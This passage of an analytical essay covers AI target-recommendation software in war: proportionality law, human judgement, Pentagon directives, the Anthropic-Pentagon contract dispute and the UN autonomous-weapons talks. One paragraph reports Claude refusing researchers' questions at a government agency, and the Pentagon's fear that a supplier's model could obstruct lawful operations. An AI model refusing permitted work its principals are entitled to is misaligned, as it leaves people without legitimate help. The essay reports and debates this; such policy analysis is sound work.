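Software may help most at this point, by tracing a lorry back to a depot, finding contradictions between reports, or warning that a picture is out of date. It cannot settle when to stop looking, because that depends on what would be lost by checking for another day and who would lose it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an army which chooses a fast, AI-assisted way of fighting cannot use the resulting lack of time as an excuse for checking less. The argument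 is strong for a road, which will still be there tomorrow, but weaker for a lorry about to disappear into a town, because the smuggler set that deadline and the army did not.

### Weighing the people on the road

The proportionality rule, in Articles 51 and 57, lists civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, but does not mention the loss of an escape route. On a narrow reading, bombing an empty stretch of highway causes almost no harm that the rule covers. On a broader reading, planners must also count the foreseeable deaths of people who are trapped under bombardment or cannot get medical supplies.

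Human Rights Watch evidently prefers the broader reading, since it objected to the strike mainly because it blocked aid and people trying to flee. The narrow reading would let an attacker trap a population inside a war zone and count only the damage to the road. But the broader reading makes the estimate far less certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a closure holds up 20,000 people for a week. About three of them will die if each faces a daily risk of death of 1 in 50,000, but about 28 will die if the risk is 1 in 5,000.

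A program could do this calculation and improve the inputs, for example by counting vehicles in the queue. A person would still have to decide how many deaths are too many for a given delay to Hezbollah's supplies. An army can program in a limit, such as the 15 civilian deaths per low-level militant that Israeli soldiers described, but whoever sets it makes that judgement in advance, without knowing anything about the particular road.

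Article 57 also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Adraee's post of 3 October named the crossing but gave no time, which made it hard for a family in the queue to act on it. The April 2026 warning led 200 trucks to move. An attacker who wants to cut a road loses little by giving warning, because the road cannot be moved, but a warning would have defeated the purpose of the strike on the shipment at Janta.

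Finally, planners must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. A program that checks every frame of video could detect a bus full of refugees sooner than a tired analyst, as it might have detected the child in Kabul. There is a reasonable case for letting such a program pause a strike on a road by itself, because a false alarm would usually only delay the strike, whereas a false alarm would kill people if the program could start a strike by itself.

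### Must the judgement be a person's?

One view is that the law regulates what attackers do and lets them choose how to identify targets. If a program can tell arms lorries from vegetable lorries more reliably than analysts can, an army may use it, and the duty to take every feasible precaution might even require it to. People made the mistakes in Kabul without any AI, so a person's involvement is little guarantee against error.

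Human Rights Watch takes the opposite position. It argues that the law requires judgements of quality and context, and assumes that someone has the training, information and time to make them. Article 57 gives this some support because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The drafters surely had people in mind in 1977, though they did not say how far those people could rely on a machine.

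The first view is convincing when someone can find out the right answer afterwards. A lorry either contained rockets or did not, so an army can test whether software or analysts judge lorries better. There is no such answer to whether expected civilian harm is excessive. Developers could train a program to agree with commanders' past decisions, but a high score would show only that the program repeated those decisions, including any unlawful ones. No test of reliability can therefore justify handing the judgement about proportionality to software.

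A rule that a person must decide is also easy to satisfy without much judgment. Human Rights Watch cites reports that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions. To have much effect, the rule would have to specify what the person must see before deciding, how much time they must have, and their right to refuse.

### A directive written for weapons

The Pentagon's best-known policy on this subject is *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which governs "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems". This directive contains the rule about "appropriate levels of human judgment" discussed in the section on Maven. The Pentagon's summary adds that the weapons must have performed reliably under realistic conditions. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version kept the ambiguities of the 2012 one, including the phrase about human judgment. According to CNAS (2023), a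 Washington think tank, that phrase has been central to the American position in UN talks.

The directive is a poor fit for software that recommends targets because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven proposes a place, an officer approves it, and a missile flies to the coordinates. Neither the software nor the missile looks like an autonomous weapon, because the software does not fire and the missile does not choose its target. But the worst error at Minab, treating a school as a naval facility, happened before anyone chose a missile. If the target-ranking program had been part of a launcher that automatically fired at the highest-ranked target, the directive would have required realistic testing of the whole system.

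The practical reason for the exclusion is that almost any map or database can influence a strike, and senior officials could not review them all as weapons. A narrower rule could cover only software that proposes or ranks targets.

American policy seems to be moving towards more automation. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Only the 2018 edition is public, so some procedures described in the first section may have changed.

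A presidential memorandum in June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That deadline passed in September, and no new directive appears to be public. If the update again covers only weapons, it won't apply to programs like Maven.

### "Any lawful use"

A supplier's contract can also limit how a military uses its software. Anthropic's terms for Claude prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. The company refused, and on 3 March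 he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk.

The war against Iran began between the refusal and that declaration, reportedly with Claude in use inside Maven. Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions would clearly have prevented this use. People approved the strikes, so the warfare was not autonomous in the usual sense, and the people under surveillance were not Americans. The public dispute was largely about weapons that attack by themselves, but the model was already helping people choose targets.

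The Pentagon feared that a supplier could obstruct a lawful operation, perhaps while soldiers' lives depended on it. It had some evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when the customer decides in secret what is lawful. The Justice Department approved the boat strikes in a classified opinion, though many lawyers consider them illegal, so the clause would let the Pentagon use a model to help select boats to strike.

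Two courts have reached opposite results under different procurement laws, though neither case was about whether AI should help to select targets. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon, and on 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled for it by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

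In October, Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

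### A moratorium and a treaty

In its June 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch addresses software that recommends targets and calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states have rules that limit such systems to what their users can understand and control, and that require reliable data and traceable results. It also wants governments to disclose how they already use AI in attacks.

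One of the main reasons given for the moratorium is that armies are adopting these systems faster than anyone can test them, and the shortage of public test results supports this. But the words "as the basis for" are vague. They could cover a program that only sorts satellite images, or exclude any program whose output an officer glances at. A moratorium would also be hard to police, since an inspector cannot tell from a strike site whether software suggested the target. And an army that gave up its software might still attack the same places from the same outdated files, only more slowly. A rule that let armies use software to question targets, but not to propose them, would keep some of the benefit.

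The UN's main negotiations cover a narrower category, weapons that select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). On 21 November 2026 a conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to draft an instrument on such weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief called this a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

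About 100 countries favoured binding rules on killer robots, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The talks work by consensus, so any one of those three can block a treaty. Even a treaty would probably not apply to a commander who approves a program's list of border crossings, because a person would still have ordered each strike. The UN is also discussing military AI more broadly under General Assembly resolution 80/58, but so far only in informal exchanges.
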